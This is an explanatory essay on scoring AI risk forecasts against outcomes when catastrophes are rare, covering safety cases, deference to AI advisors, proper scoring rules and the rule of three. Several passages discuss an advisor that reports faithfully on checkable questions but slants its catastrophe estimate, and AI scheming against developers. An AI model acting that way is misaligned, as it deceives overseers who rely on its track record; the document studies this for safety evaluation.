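# Scoring AI risk judgments against later outcomes when catastrophes are rare

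## What is being scored, and why would anyone rely on the score?

Forecast scoring means recording a probability before an event and comparing it with what happened. Weather services do this for rain, and the same procedure works for AI risk. Before a company releases an AI system, it can ask a second AI system how likely the first is to cause a given harm within a given period, record the answer, and note the outcome when the period ends. The second system is the *advisor*, and its past probabilities, paired with the outcomes, are its *track record*.

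How fast a track record grows depends on the harm. *Minor incidents*, such as a customer-service agent refunding the wrong account or a coding agent deleting a file that somebody needed, are small and common enough for many cases to accumulate. A *catastrophe* is a harm so large and so rare that the record contains no case of it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the word by severity alone, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples, but scoring is difficult because there are no recorded cases. An advisor can give a probability for either kind of harm, but people can check it against outcomes only for minor incidents.

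### Turning a harm into a question

A forecast question needs a *resolution*, the point at which someone settles it as yes or no. "Will this system be harmful?" can't be resolved unless it is narrowed to a specific event and deadline, as in "Will this system send one customer's private data to another within twelve months of release?"

The wording of the event also changes its probability, sometimes by many orders of magnitude. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the event that one particular interaction causes harm with the event that some interaction causes harm during the year. If the chance of harm is one in a billion per interaction, and the system has a billion independent interactions in a year, the chance of at least one harm that year is about 63%. Two advisors who answer "one in a billion" and "63%" may therefore agree completely about the system.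 The *base rate*, which is how often the event happens in the group of cases considered, is likewise meaningless until someone has said what counts as a case.

Scoring a forecast of an AI catastrophe also requires deciding whether AI caused it. Clymer and colleagues say AI systems cause a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely to occur without the systems' direct involvement, whether they acted alone or a human misused them. Whoever resolves the question therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened without that involvement. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) builds this kind of comparison into its measure of danger. It defines the danger of releasing an answer as the resulting change, compared with withholding the answer, in the log-odds of a harmful event named in advance (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens over the chance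 that it doesn't). This measure is arguably better for making a decision, but it is worse for building a track record, because once an answer is released, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had been withheld.

### Why ask an advisor at all?

A developer could count failures in testing instead of consulting the advisor, but one problem is that testing covers far fewer inputs than deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that an AI system may face thousands or millions of inputs in evaluation and billions after deployment. A failure that occurs once in a hundred million inputs has about a 1% chance of appearing in a million tests, but it will occur ten times on average in a billion uses.

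Tests can also differ in kind from real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than in production. That is reassuring, but the evaluations still gave the wrong number. The gap seems to come from how the models interpreted the purpose of the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. Other evaluations may overestimate how well agents do in production.

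Somebody has to turn test results into a probability for the real deployment, and that step is a judgment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes ways to examine the AI system: fixed evaluations, monitoring in training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. A track record instead shows how accurate the person making that judgment has been in the past.

### Deference as a safety argument

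Work on safety cases gives the fullest reason for wanting such a record. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In the version Clymer and colleagues adapt for AI, the developer argues that the probability of catastrophe during a stated deployment window is below an acceptable threshold. They use 0.1% as an example and want lower thresholds for worse outcomes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea's spread to the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UK AI Security Institute. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

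Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- *Inability*: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: the system could not get past the safeguards around it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisors judge that the system is safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more capable, and to reach deference once the systems and their surroundings are too complex for people to assess. They compare deference to a regulator's reliance on human experts.

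They ask two things of an advisor. It must be at least as competent and informed as the relevant human decision-makers, with expertise in machine learning and AI safety and "superb judgment and calibration in a variety of contexts". It must also be trustworthy, by which they mean that it gives judgments of this quality whenever it can. An advisor only has to be as reliable as the people who would otherwise decide, which suggests scoring those people on the same questions.

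Clymer and colleagues think the competence half of an advisor's credibility should be easy to verify by watching how the advisor behaves. The most direct way for an advisor to show that it is calibrated is through a record on checkable questions. They come close to proposing such a record in an appendix, where they suggest a retrospective "performance review". The developer would preserve the advisor's weights and memory, evaluate its decisions later, and reward it accordingly. Human regulators already work under something similar, because their mistakes often come out in retrospect. If human institutions are at risk of losing power, the weights and memory could be destroyed to make it harder for a hostile AI system to set up a rival scheme of rewards. Clymer and colleagues rate the whole approach as highly practical but think it can give only weak assurance, since nobody can be confident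 of having modelled an AI system's motives correctly.

They acknowledge a more basic difficulty. One of their arguments for trusting an advisor requires that the evaluation tasks not differ too drastically from the tasks on which people will defer to it. Yet deference is most useful where developers cannot evaluate the work on their own. Their example is an advisor that reads thousands of pages of machine-learning research and reports whether the results show a system to be safe. A probability of catastrophe is even harder to evaluate, because there may never be an answer to check it against.

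Feakins and colleagues raise a different objection: AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, whereas in established safety engineering a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. By that standard, a single probability given on release day is weak evidence, no matter how good the advisor is. It would make more sense to ask for one repeatedly, during development and after release, and to keep every answer.

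### Deferring on work that nobody can check

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay Ryan Greenblatt published with Redwood Research in February 2026, defines deferring as having AI systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. In full deference, people trust the AI systems with everything and have no working defence if that trust is misplaced. Partial deference can proceed task by task, and asking an AI advisor for a probability while people keep the decision is a mild form of it. However, *Types of Handoff to AIs* separates handing off trust from handing off decision-making and notes that either can happen without the other. A release board that keeps its vote but has no way to question the advisor's number has arguably already handed off trust.

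Much of the work Greenblatt has in mind is open-ended and conceptually confusing, with poor feedback loops or none. For such work, Greenblatt wants AI systems that are good at forecasting and calibrated across many domains, perhaps beyond the human level. Greenblatt also suggests a test in which an AI system that nobody has trained to forecast gets a huge budget and is asked for the most accurate forecasts it can produce. To do well, it might have to fine-tune a copy of itself for the job, combine many sources and decide where to focus its effort. The test would exercise skills that matter for uncheckable work on a task whose answers people can check.

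If developers train a system directly on forecasts, good results may show only that it has learned a heuristic that works for that kind of question and no other. The same concern could apply to an advisor optimised for its score on minor incidents.

Redwood Research acknowledges that such tests can't show the consequences of some actions AI systems might take after a handover, because those actions are too risky or costly to try even once. The essay also mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming, in which AI systems secretly work against them while appearing cooperative. That is a large assumption to make about an advisor whose job is to say whether other AI systems are safe.

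### A thousand deployments

Suppose an advisor gave two probabilities before each of 1,000 deployments, one for a minor incident and one for a catastrophe. It put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 each time. About 50 of the deployments ended in a minor incident, a base rate of 5%, and none ended in a catastrophe.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the advisor is well calibrated, about one in ten of the deployments to which it assigned a 10% chance of a minor incident should have had one. *Discrimination* is assigning higher probabilities to cases where the event is more likely. An advisor can have either without the other. For example, one that assigned 5% to every deployment would be well calibrated on these 1,000 deployments but wouldn't help anyone decide which to hold back.

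Now suppose 800 of the deployments had 16 incidents between them, while the other 200 had 34. An advisor that assigned a risk of 2% to the first group and 17% to the second would be calibrated and would also discriminate between them. If it had assigned 0.2% and 1.7%, it would have ranked the deployments just as well but predicted 5 incidents in total when 50 occurred. That error would not matter to a developer who only wanted to know which systems to inspect first, but one who compared each estimate with a safety threshold would have released systems ten times as risky as estimated.

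*Honest reporting* means stating the probability that one's own assessment supports. An honest advisor can still be badly calibrated, because its assessment can be wrong. Poor calibration can also come from a reporting policy. Someone estimating the risk that a system leads a user to self-harm may deliberately report an upper confidence bound to err on the side of caution, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes, or a lower bound to avoid unnecessary regulation. Either policy would worsen an advisor's score even if its underlying assessment was sound.

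The worrying case is an advisor that reports faithfully on every question that will resolve but slants its answer on the one that will not, because its track record would still look excellent. Clymer and colleagues discuss two ways to rule this out without counting outcomes. One is to locate the advisor's beliefs inside the model and compare them with its statements, though they judged in 2024 that no empirical work had definitively located a model's beliefs. The other is to consult several advisors, argue that they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way unless they are faking good behaviour, and then show that they are not faking.

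The advisor put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the 0.1% threshold. If the true probability were 1 in 500, the deployment should not have gone ahead, so applying the threshold requires calibrated estimates. The catastrophe record can't be used to measure calibration. At 1 in 10,000, a thousand deployments should produce 0.1 catastrophes on average, so a count of zero is unsurprising, but it would be just as unsurprising at 1 in a million. Nor can anyone check discrimination, because there are no catastrophes to distinguish from the other outcomes and the advisor gave every deployment the same probability.

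That leaves the other column, with 50 minor incidents and 950 uneventful releases. Those outcomes test the advisor on smaller harms and on probabilities around 5%, which is 500 times the catastrophe estimate. They would be relevant evidence about that estimate if the advisor used the same reasoning for both sets of numbers, or if small and large failures share causes. But the advisor may have learned what ordinary failures look like and be guessing about catastrophes. It is therefore unclear which parts of the record, if any, help assess the 1 in 10,000 estimate.

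## What do proper scoring rules reward when the event is rare?

Grading a track record requires a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The simplest candidate penalizes a forecast by its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 10% then gets a penalty of 0.1 if nothing happens and 0.9 if the event occurs. This is a bad rule for rare events. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the average penalty is q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f, which equals q + f(1 − 2q). Whenever q is below one half, the penalty falls as f falls. An advisor could therefore minimize its average penalty by answering 0% to every question about an unlikely event, however unlikely it believed the event to be.

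Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call propriety essential for evaluating forecasts and warn about improper rules that look sensible.

Seismologists used a "parimutuel gambling score", in which a forecaster wins or loses according to how its probability compares with the average of all the forecasts in the game. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this score is improper in general. In one of their cases, the true probability of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000 and each model plays against a reference forecast of 4 in 1,000. A forecast of zero then has an expected reward of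 about 0.0010, compared with 0.0009 for a forecast of the true probability.

### The Brier and log scores

The *Brier score* squares the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecast f costs (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. Its expected value is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast. It is zero when f = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

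The *log score* is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Its expected value is

−q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f),

and the slope of this expression as f changes is (f − q) / (f(1 − f)). The slope is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected score has a single lowest point at f = q. The log score is strictly proper too. (Some authors flip the sign of both scores so that higher is better.)

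Even a forecaster who knows q pays something under either rule, because the outcome is still uncertain. The *excess score* subtracts that unavoidable part. For the Brier score it is (f − q)². For the log score it is

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)),

which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Outside a simulation, nobody knows q, so nobody can calculate the excess of a single forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replays simulated worlds, usually 1,000 times from the same starting point, and treats the share of replays in which an event occurs as its true probability. It uses the excess Brier score for questions with a true probability between 5% and 95%, and the excess log score for *tail questions*, which have a true probability of 5% or less.

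The table illustrates the reason for switching, using a true probability of 1 in 1,000. It gives the expected excess across 1,000 such questions, on which one event should occur on average.

| Forecast | Compared with the truth | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "never" | 0.0010 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 10 times too low | 0.00081 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 10 times too high | 0.081 | 6.74 |
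| 0.05 | 50 times too high | 2.40 | 46.3 |

The Brier column depends only on the absolute size of the error. At these probabilities a forecast can't be much too low, so "never" is barely penalized. Serafini and colleagues note that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. If the truth is 1 in 1,000, "never" beats 1 in 400, even though "never" is false and 1 in 400 is a decent estimate of a very small number. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this is a reason to stop using the score.

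### Overestimates and underestimates

For small probabilities, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and the excess log score simplifies to about

q(r − 1 − ln r), where r = f/q.

A tenfold overestimate (r = 10) therefore worsens the expected log score by about 6.7q per question, and a tenfold underestimate (r = 0.1) by about 1.4q. This may be surprising, because the log score is often thought to penalize underestimates of risk more severely.

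The log score's reputation for penalizing underestimates of rare events more than overestimates comes from comparing errors by subtraction. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) considers pairs of forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. Both get the same expected Brier score, but the more uncertain forecast gets a better expected log score. If the true probability is 10 in 10,000, forecasts of 1 and 19 in 10,000 both miss by 9 in 10,000, but the low one has more than five times the expected log-score penalty, relative to forecasting the true probability. When two forecasts are instead wrong by the same factor, the high one does worse. Ratios seem more natural for catastrophes, since people who disagree about those usually disagree by orders of magnitude.

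The timing of the penalty also matters. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and exactly one event occurs. Compared with a forecaster who gives the true probability, one who always says 1 in 100 loses about 0.009 on each of the 999 uneventful questions, or 9.0 in total, and recovers 2.3 when the event happens. A forecaster who always says 1 in 10,000 does slightly better than the first on each uneventful question, gaining 0.9 in total, and so has the best record of the three until the event happens and they lose 2.3.

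The record contains no catastrophes so far. In the thousand deployments described earlier, none of which ended in catastrophe, an advisor that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 each time has a total log score of 0.1. One that said 1 in 500 has a total of 2.0, and one that said 1 in a million has a total of 0.001. The scores rank the advisors by optimism, and would do so whatever the true risk was. This is consistent with the proof of propriety, which concerns an average over both outcomes, because the record contains only one of them.

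Jewson proposes replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened, which ranks forecasters in the same order as the log score. Jewson concludes that in the worked example the likelihood is higher for the nonzero forecast in every sample, but this is true only of samples that contain at least one event. At an event rate of 1 in 1,000, about 37% of records with 1,000 cases contain no events, and in those the forecaster who said "never" gets a perfect log score.

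If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it occurs, the log score gives an infinite penalty, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good later forecasts are. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when it matters whether a probability is very low or extremely low, because it gives forecasters a reason to think carefully before reporting a tiny number.

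In practice, people often limit the penalty. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same language model on about 7,000 news questions with five different proper rules as the reward. They raised any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring it, which capped the log penalty at about 6.9. This is a sensible way to stabilise training, but forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million then receive the same reward. Training an advisor this way would not reward accuracy in catastrophe estimates below 1 in 1,000.

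Training on the five rules also produced different forecasters, although all five have the same best answer. The model trained on the Brier score was best at ranking events by likelihood, and the one trained on the log score was best calibrated. The differences in overall accuracy were small, and the main comparison used only one training run per rule. About 28% of the test events happened, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare events. It does suggest that knowing a rule is proper isn't enough to predict what a system will learn from limited data.

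### Is it rational to report the high end of a range?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the log score gives forecasters a reason to inflate their estimates. Overestimating a tiny risk barely affects a track record, they say, while assigning zero to an event that then happens ruins it. Nobody has a precise estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, so a rational forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end.

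Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability of an event is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Under any scoring rule, a given forecast earns some score A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, so its expected score is qA + (1 − q)B, where q is the true probability. Averaging this expected score over the two possible values of q gives the same result as setting q to their average, about 1 in 200. The forecaster therefore expects the same score from any given report as someone certain that the probability is 1 in 200, which makes 1 in 200 an optimal report under any proper rule.

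Reporting the high end, 1 in 100, would worsen the expected log score by 0.0015 per question compared with reporting the honest answer, 1 in 200. Reporting 1 in 10,000, which is halfway between the two estimates by ratio, would worsen it by about 0.015, so erring upward is safer here. The honest answer also looks high, since it is within a factor of two of the top of the range and 5,000 times the bottom. The log score's asymmetric penalty doesn't explain this, because the Brier score penalises equal errors in either direction equally and leads to the same 1 in 200.

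Narayanan and Kapoor more or less concede this in a footnote, where they say that a forecaster with a range of beliefs has an incentive to report the mean, and that the median might be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief. The mean and median can be very far apart. If a forecaster thought there was a 60% chance that the event's probability was 1 in a million and a 40% chance that it was 1 in 100, the median would be 1 in a million and the mean about 1 in 250.

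The mean seems to be the right number to use when deciding whether to release an AI system. If a developer released many unrelated systems and had this 60–40 uncertainty about each, about 1 in 250 would end in catastrophe. That is four times the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, even though the forecaster thinks any one system's risk is probably far below it. A reader would still want to know about the split, because an advisor confident of 1 in 250 and one torn between two theories can report the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that nobody could catch a forecaster who routinely overstates tiny risks, but whether anyone could depends on how many outcomes there are to score.

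Rewarding only the top forecaster can also defeat a proper rule, and for rare events it pushes estimates down. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such contests encourage gambling. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Suppose a developer scores ten advisors on one question with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and keeps the one with the best score. The advisor with the lowest forecast will win 99.9% of the time, so each advisor has an incentive to forecast lower than the others, even though the scoring rule is proper.

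### The advisor that always answers no

Minor incidents do occur, so we can use their record to detect an advisor that always answers 0%, but a raw Brier score detects it poorly. Over the thousand deployments, 50 of which had a minor incident, such an advisor is right 950 times and scores 0.05. That looks excellent compared with the 0.25 it would score by always answering 50%, but it mostly reflects how rare incidents are.

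A *skill score* corrects for this by comparing the advisor with a reference forecast, usually the base rate:

skill = 1 − (advisor's score / reference's score).

A score of zero means the forecast is no better than the reference, a negative score means it is worse, and 100% means it is perfect. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses this measure for events such as extreme temperatures. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also uses a base-rate reference to test whether language models add any information about questions from prediction markets.

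The next table applies it to four advisors. As before, 800 of the deployments had 16 incidents in total and the other 200 had 34. Two of the advisors can tell the groups apart, but one of them gives probabilities that are ten times too low.

| Advisor's answers | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0500 | −5% | infinite | minus infinity |
| Always 5% (base rate) | 0.0475 | 0% | 0.199 | 0% |
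| 2% or 17% | 0.0439 | +8% | 0.170 | +15% |
| 0.2% or 1.7% | 0.0488 | −3% | 0.242 | −22% |

The always-no advisor now scores slightly worse than someone who knows only the base rate. The advisor that underestimates risks tenfold also has negative skill, despite ranking the deployments correctly, and its error is much clearer in the log score than in the Brier score.

An advisor that always gives a catastrophe zero probability has a Brier skill score of −q/(1 − q), where q is the base rate and skill is measured against always forecasting q. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about −0.1%. The score still shows that the advisor adds nothing, but it barely distinguishes a forecast of "never" from the correct base rate.

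An advisor with good judgment can also have low skill. The advisor that answered 2% or 17% matched the observed frequency in each group, but its skill was only 8%. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that even perfect predictions can score close to the base-rate forecast when the true risks are all close to the average. If every deployment had a true risk of 5%, the best possible advisor would have an expected skill of about zero.

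Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. This is because the reference's score depends on the outcomes the advisor is predicting. When few events happen, the reference's score is small, and dividing by it magnifies the advisor's errors. This gives the advisor a reason to forecast as though the period will be quiet. If the reference is the period's own base rate, then on 100 questions that each have a true probability of 5%, the answer with the best expected Brier skill is about 4%. With 1,000 questions it is about 4.9%, so the distortion fades as the record grows. Fixing the reference forecast in advance doesn't help, because its score still falls when few events happen. With a fixed reference of 5%, the best answer on 100 questions is about 3.7%. Dividing by a number fixed in advance, such as the reference's score from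 the previous year, removes the distortion. If no events happen at all, as with catastrophes, the reference from the same period has a score of zero and the skill score is undefined.

### Mixing common and rare events

An advisor's record will usually contain questions with very different base rates, so its average raw score also depends on how easy the questions were. Hoessly simulated clinical prediction problems with different underlying risks. In one simulation, a model that predicted every patient's true risk exactly had a median Brier score of 0.168. In another, a model that added ten percentage points to every patient's risk got a better score, 0.064, because its patients' outcomes were easier to predict.

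Paleka and colleagues show how this can reverse a ranking even when two forecasters answer the same questions. They imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events with a base rate of 5%. Forecasting the base rate gives an average Brier score of 0.25 on the first set and 0.0475 on the second, where lower is better. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% questions, and so averages (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the 50% questions, and so averages (0.15 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, although the first perfectly predicts the events that a risk advisor is supposed to anticipate.

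They also say that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of rare-event and coin-flip questions, this is true only when the rare events' base rate is below about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score by 0.01 per coin-flip question. Perfect foresight improves it by 0.0475 per rare-event question at a base rate of 5%, but by only 0.001 at 1 in 1,000.

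Switching to the log score narrows the gap in the original example but doesn't close it. A forecaster would score 0.15 on the coin-flip questions by correctly sorting them into chances of 82% and 18%. On that assumption, the average log scores are about 0.347 for the forecaster with perfect foresight of rare events and 0.338 for the one with skill on the coin-flip questions.

A better remedy is to calculate skill separately for each group of questions. The rare-event forecaster then has a Brier skill of 100% on rare events and 0% on coin-flips, while the other forecaster has 0% on rare events and 40% on coin-flips. A developer that wants warnings about unusual failures can see which forecaster to choose.

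Scores on rare events alone can be misleading, though. In one of the simulations by Lee and colleagues, a strategy game called FreeCiv, all 24 language models overestimated rare events, with average forecasts between 13% and 34% when the true average was 2%. Nine of the models still beat the base-rate forecast on these questions. These nine gave the lowest probabilities overall, which worsened their scores on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Their advantage on rare events seems to come largely from a general tendency to give low probabilities, which the always-no advisor takes to the extreme.

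## How many outcomes does it take to tell a good judge of rare events from a bad one?

A record with no catastrophes is still evidence against some estimates. Suppose an advisor gave each of the 1,000 deployments the same probability of catastrophe, p. If the deployments are independent, the chance that none of them ends in catastrophe is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The table gives the chance of no catastrophes for several values of p, over both 1,000 and 30,000 deployments.

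| Stated risk per deployment | No catastrophe in 1,000 | No catastrophe in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.14 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 0.97 |

Suppose an AI advisor gives the same risk estimate for each of 1,000 independent cases, and no catastrophe occurs in any of them. An advisor that said 1 in 100 was almost certainly wrong, but one that said 1 in 1,000 may well have been right. Lower estimates are hard to tell apart, because a record with no catastrophes is only 1.1 times as likely if the true risk is 1 in a million as it is if the risk is 1 in 10,000.

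One catastrophe wouldn't settle the matter either. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per deployment, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 deployments is 9.5%, so by the usual 5% standard it would take two catastrophes to refute the advisor's estimate.

### The rule of three

The same calculation, run backwards, gives the highest risk that a quiet record leaves open. Take n independent cases and find the p at which all of them would pass without an event only 5% of the time:

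(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form for small medical studies. The approximation is called the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without a complication. For 30 patients, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

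For 1,000 quiet deployments, the bound is 0.3%, three times the 0.1% threshold. A developer relying on the count alone would need about 3,000 quiet deployments to get under the threshold, about 30,000 to support the advisor's figure of 1 in 10,000, and three million to support 1 in a million. At 1,000 releases a year, reaching 30,000 quiet deployments would take 30 years.

People can easily mistake the bound for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use 3/n when they assign a frequency to some side effects found only after a drug went on sale. If the trials were small, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A bound of 0.3% means that if the true risk were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of records this long would contain no events. It doesn't contradict an advisor who puts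 the risk at 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose a tester restarts the count after every failure, without repairing anything, and stops at the first run of 3,000 failure-free cases. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the tester will get such a run after about 19,000 cases on average, and could then present it as evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

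In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) present a method that avoids this problem. It gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session with an AI system will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%.

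By the rule of three, 30 quiet sessions would do for 10%. These sessions weren't quiet, though. The data contained 538 categories of failure, and every new one that turned up kept the bound high. Letting an AI model do most of the labelling cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method also requires independent sessions, drawn from the mix of tasks the system will meet in deployment or from one that differs from it in a known way. And 10% is a thousand times the advisor's catastrophe estimate. (In fairness, the two numbers measure different things, since most new kinds of failure will be minor.)

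### A billion hours without failure

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A standard requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of one such failure. The requirement excluded software faults. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) called this exemption unreasonable and asked what it would take to show that a program met the standard.

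They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no preference among the possible rates. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for any length of time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again. An observer would have to watch a program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before believing that it will more likely than not survive another billion. On the equivalent assumption, 1,000 deployments without a catastrophe give about an even chance that the next 1,000 will pass without one.

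Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since hardly anyone thinks a carefully built program is as likely to have one failure rate as any other. They also worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer must already put that chance at 46%, and the test raises it to 50%. Similarly, if an advisor estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000, nearly all of the support for that estimate after 1,000 deployments without a catastrophe must come from something other than the number of deployments.

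Even if the method used to build the system has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, its record provides far too little of that support. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%.

Repairing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that remain rarely cause failures. In test data from a command and control system, raising the mean time to failure from 289 to 1,054 units of running time took nearly 12 times as much testing in total. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program. Retraining an AI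 model presumably raises the same worry on a larger scale.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought the basic message was valid. They denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, although other writers had credited them with figures such as 1 in 10,000. By then, cheaper computing had made it feasible to simulate far more tests. But once the number of tests is no longer the main constraint, they wrote, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it recognises failures correctly. AI developers can also simulate huge numbers of deployments, but more simulation would not remove errors like the gap Hsu and Arnesen found between evaluations and production.

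### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Counting quiet cases tests one advisor's estimate, but a developer may want to know which of two advisors is better. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that finding out is hopeless for small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

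Their footnote derives these numbers. G's floor is ε = 0.01, and the two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below it. F's average advantage over all questions is proportional to ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score. The noise in each forecaster's average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, N. For the noise to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to grow like 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives 10⁸ and 10¹² questions.

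This leaves out the constants, and it is possible to put them back. Averaging F's advantage over all questions gives about ε²/4 for the log score and ε³/3 for the Brier score. F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when the expected gap is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the observed gap, so

N = 1.645² × V / d²,

where d is the average advantage per question and V is the variance, per question, of the difference between the two scores. With separate question sets, V is the sum of the two forecasters' own variances, because the luck in one set has nothing to do with the luck in the other.

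| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question (d) | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance of one forecaster's score | 0.25 | 0.039 |
| Forecasts each, on separate questions | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Forecasts each, on the same questions | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Of these, questions with a true probability below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

For separate questions, the footnote's estimate of how many outcomes are needed is about right for the Brier score but about twenty times too low for the log score. So far, the recalculation only strengthens the argument.

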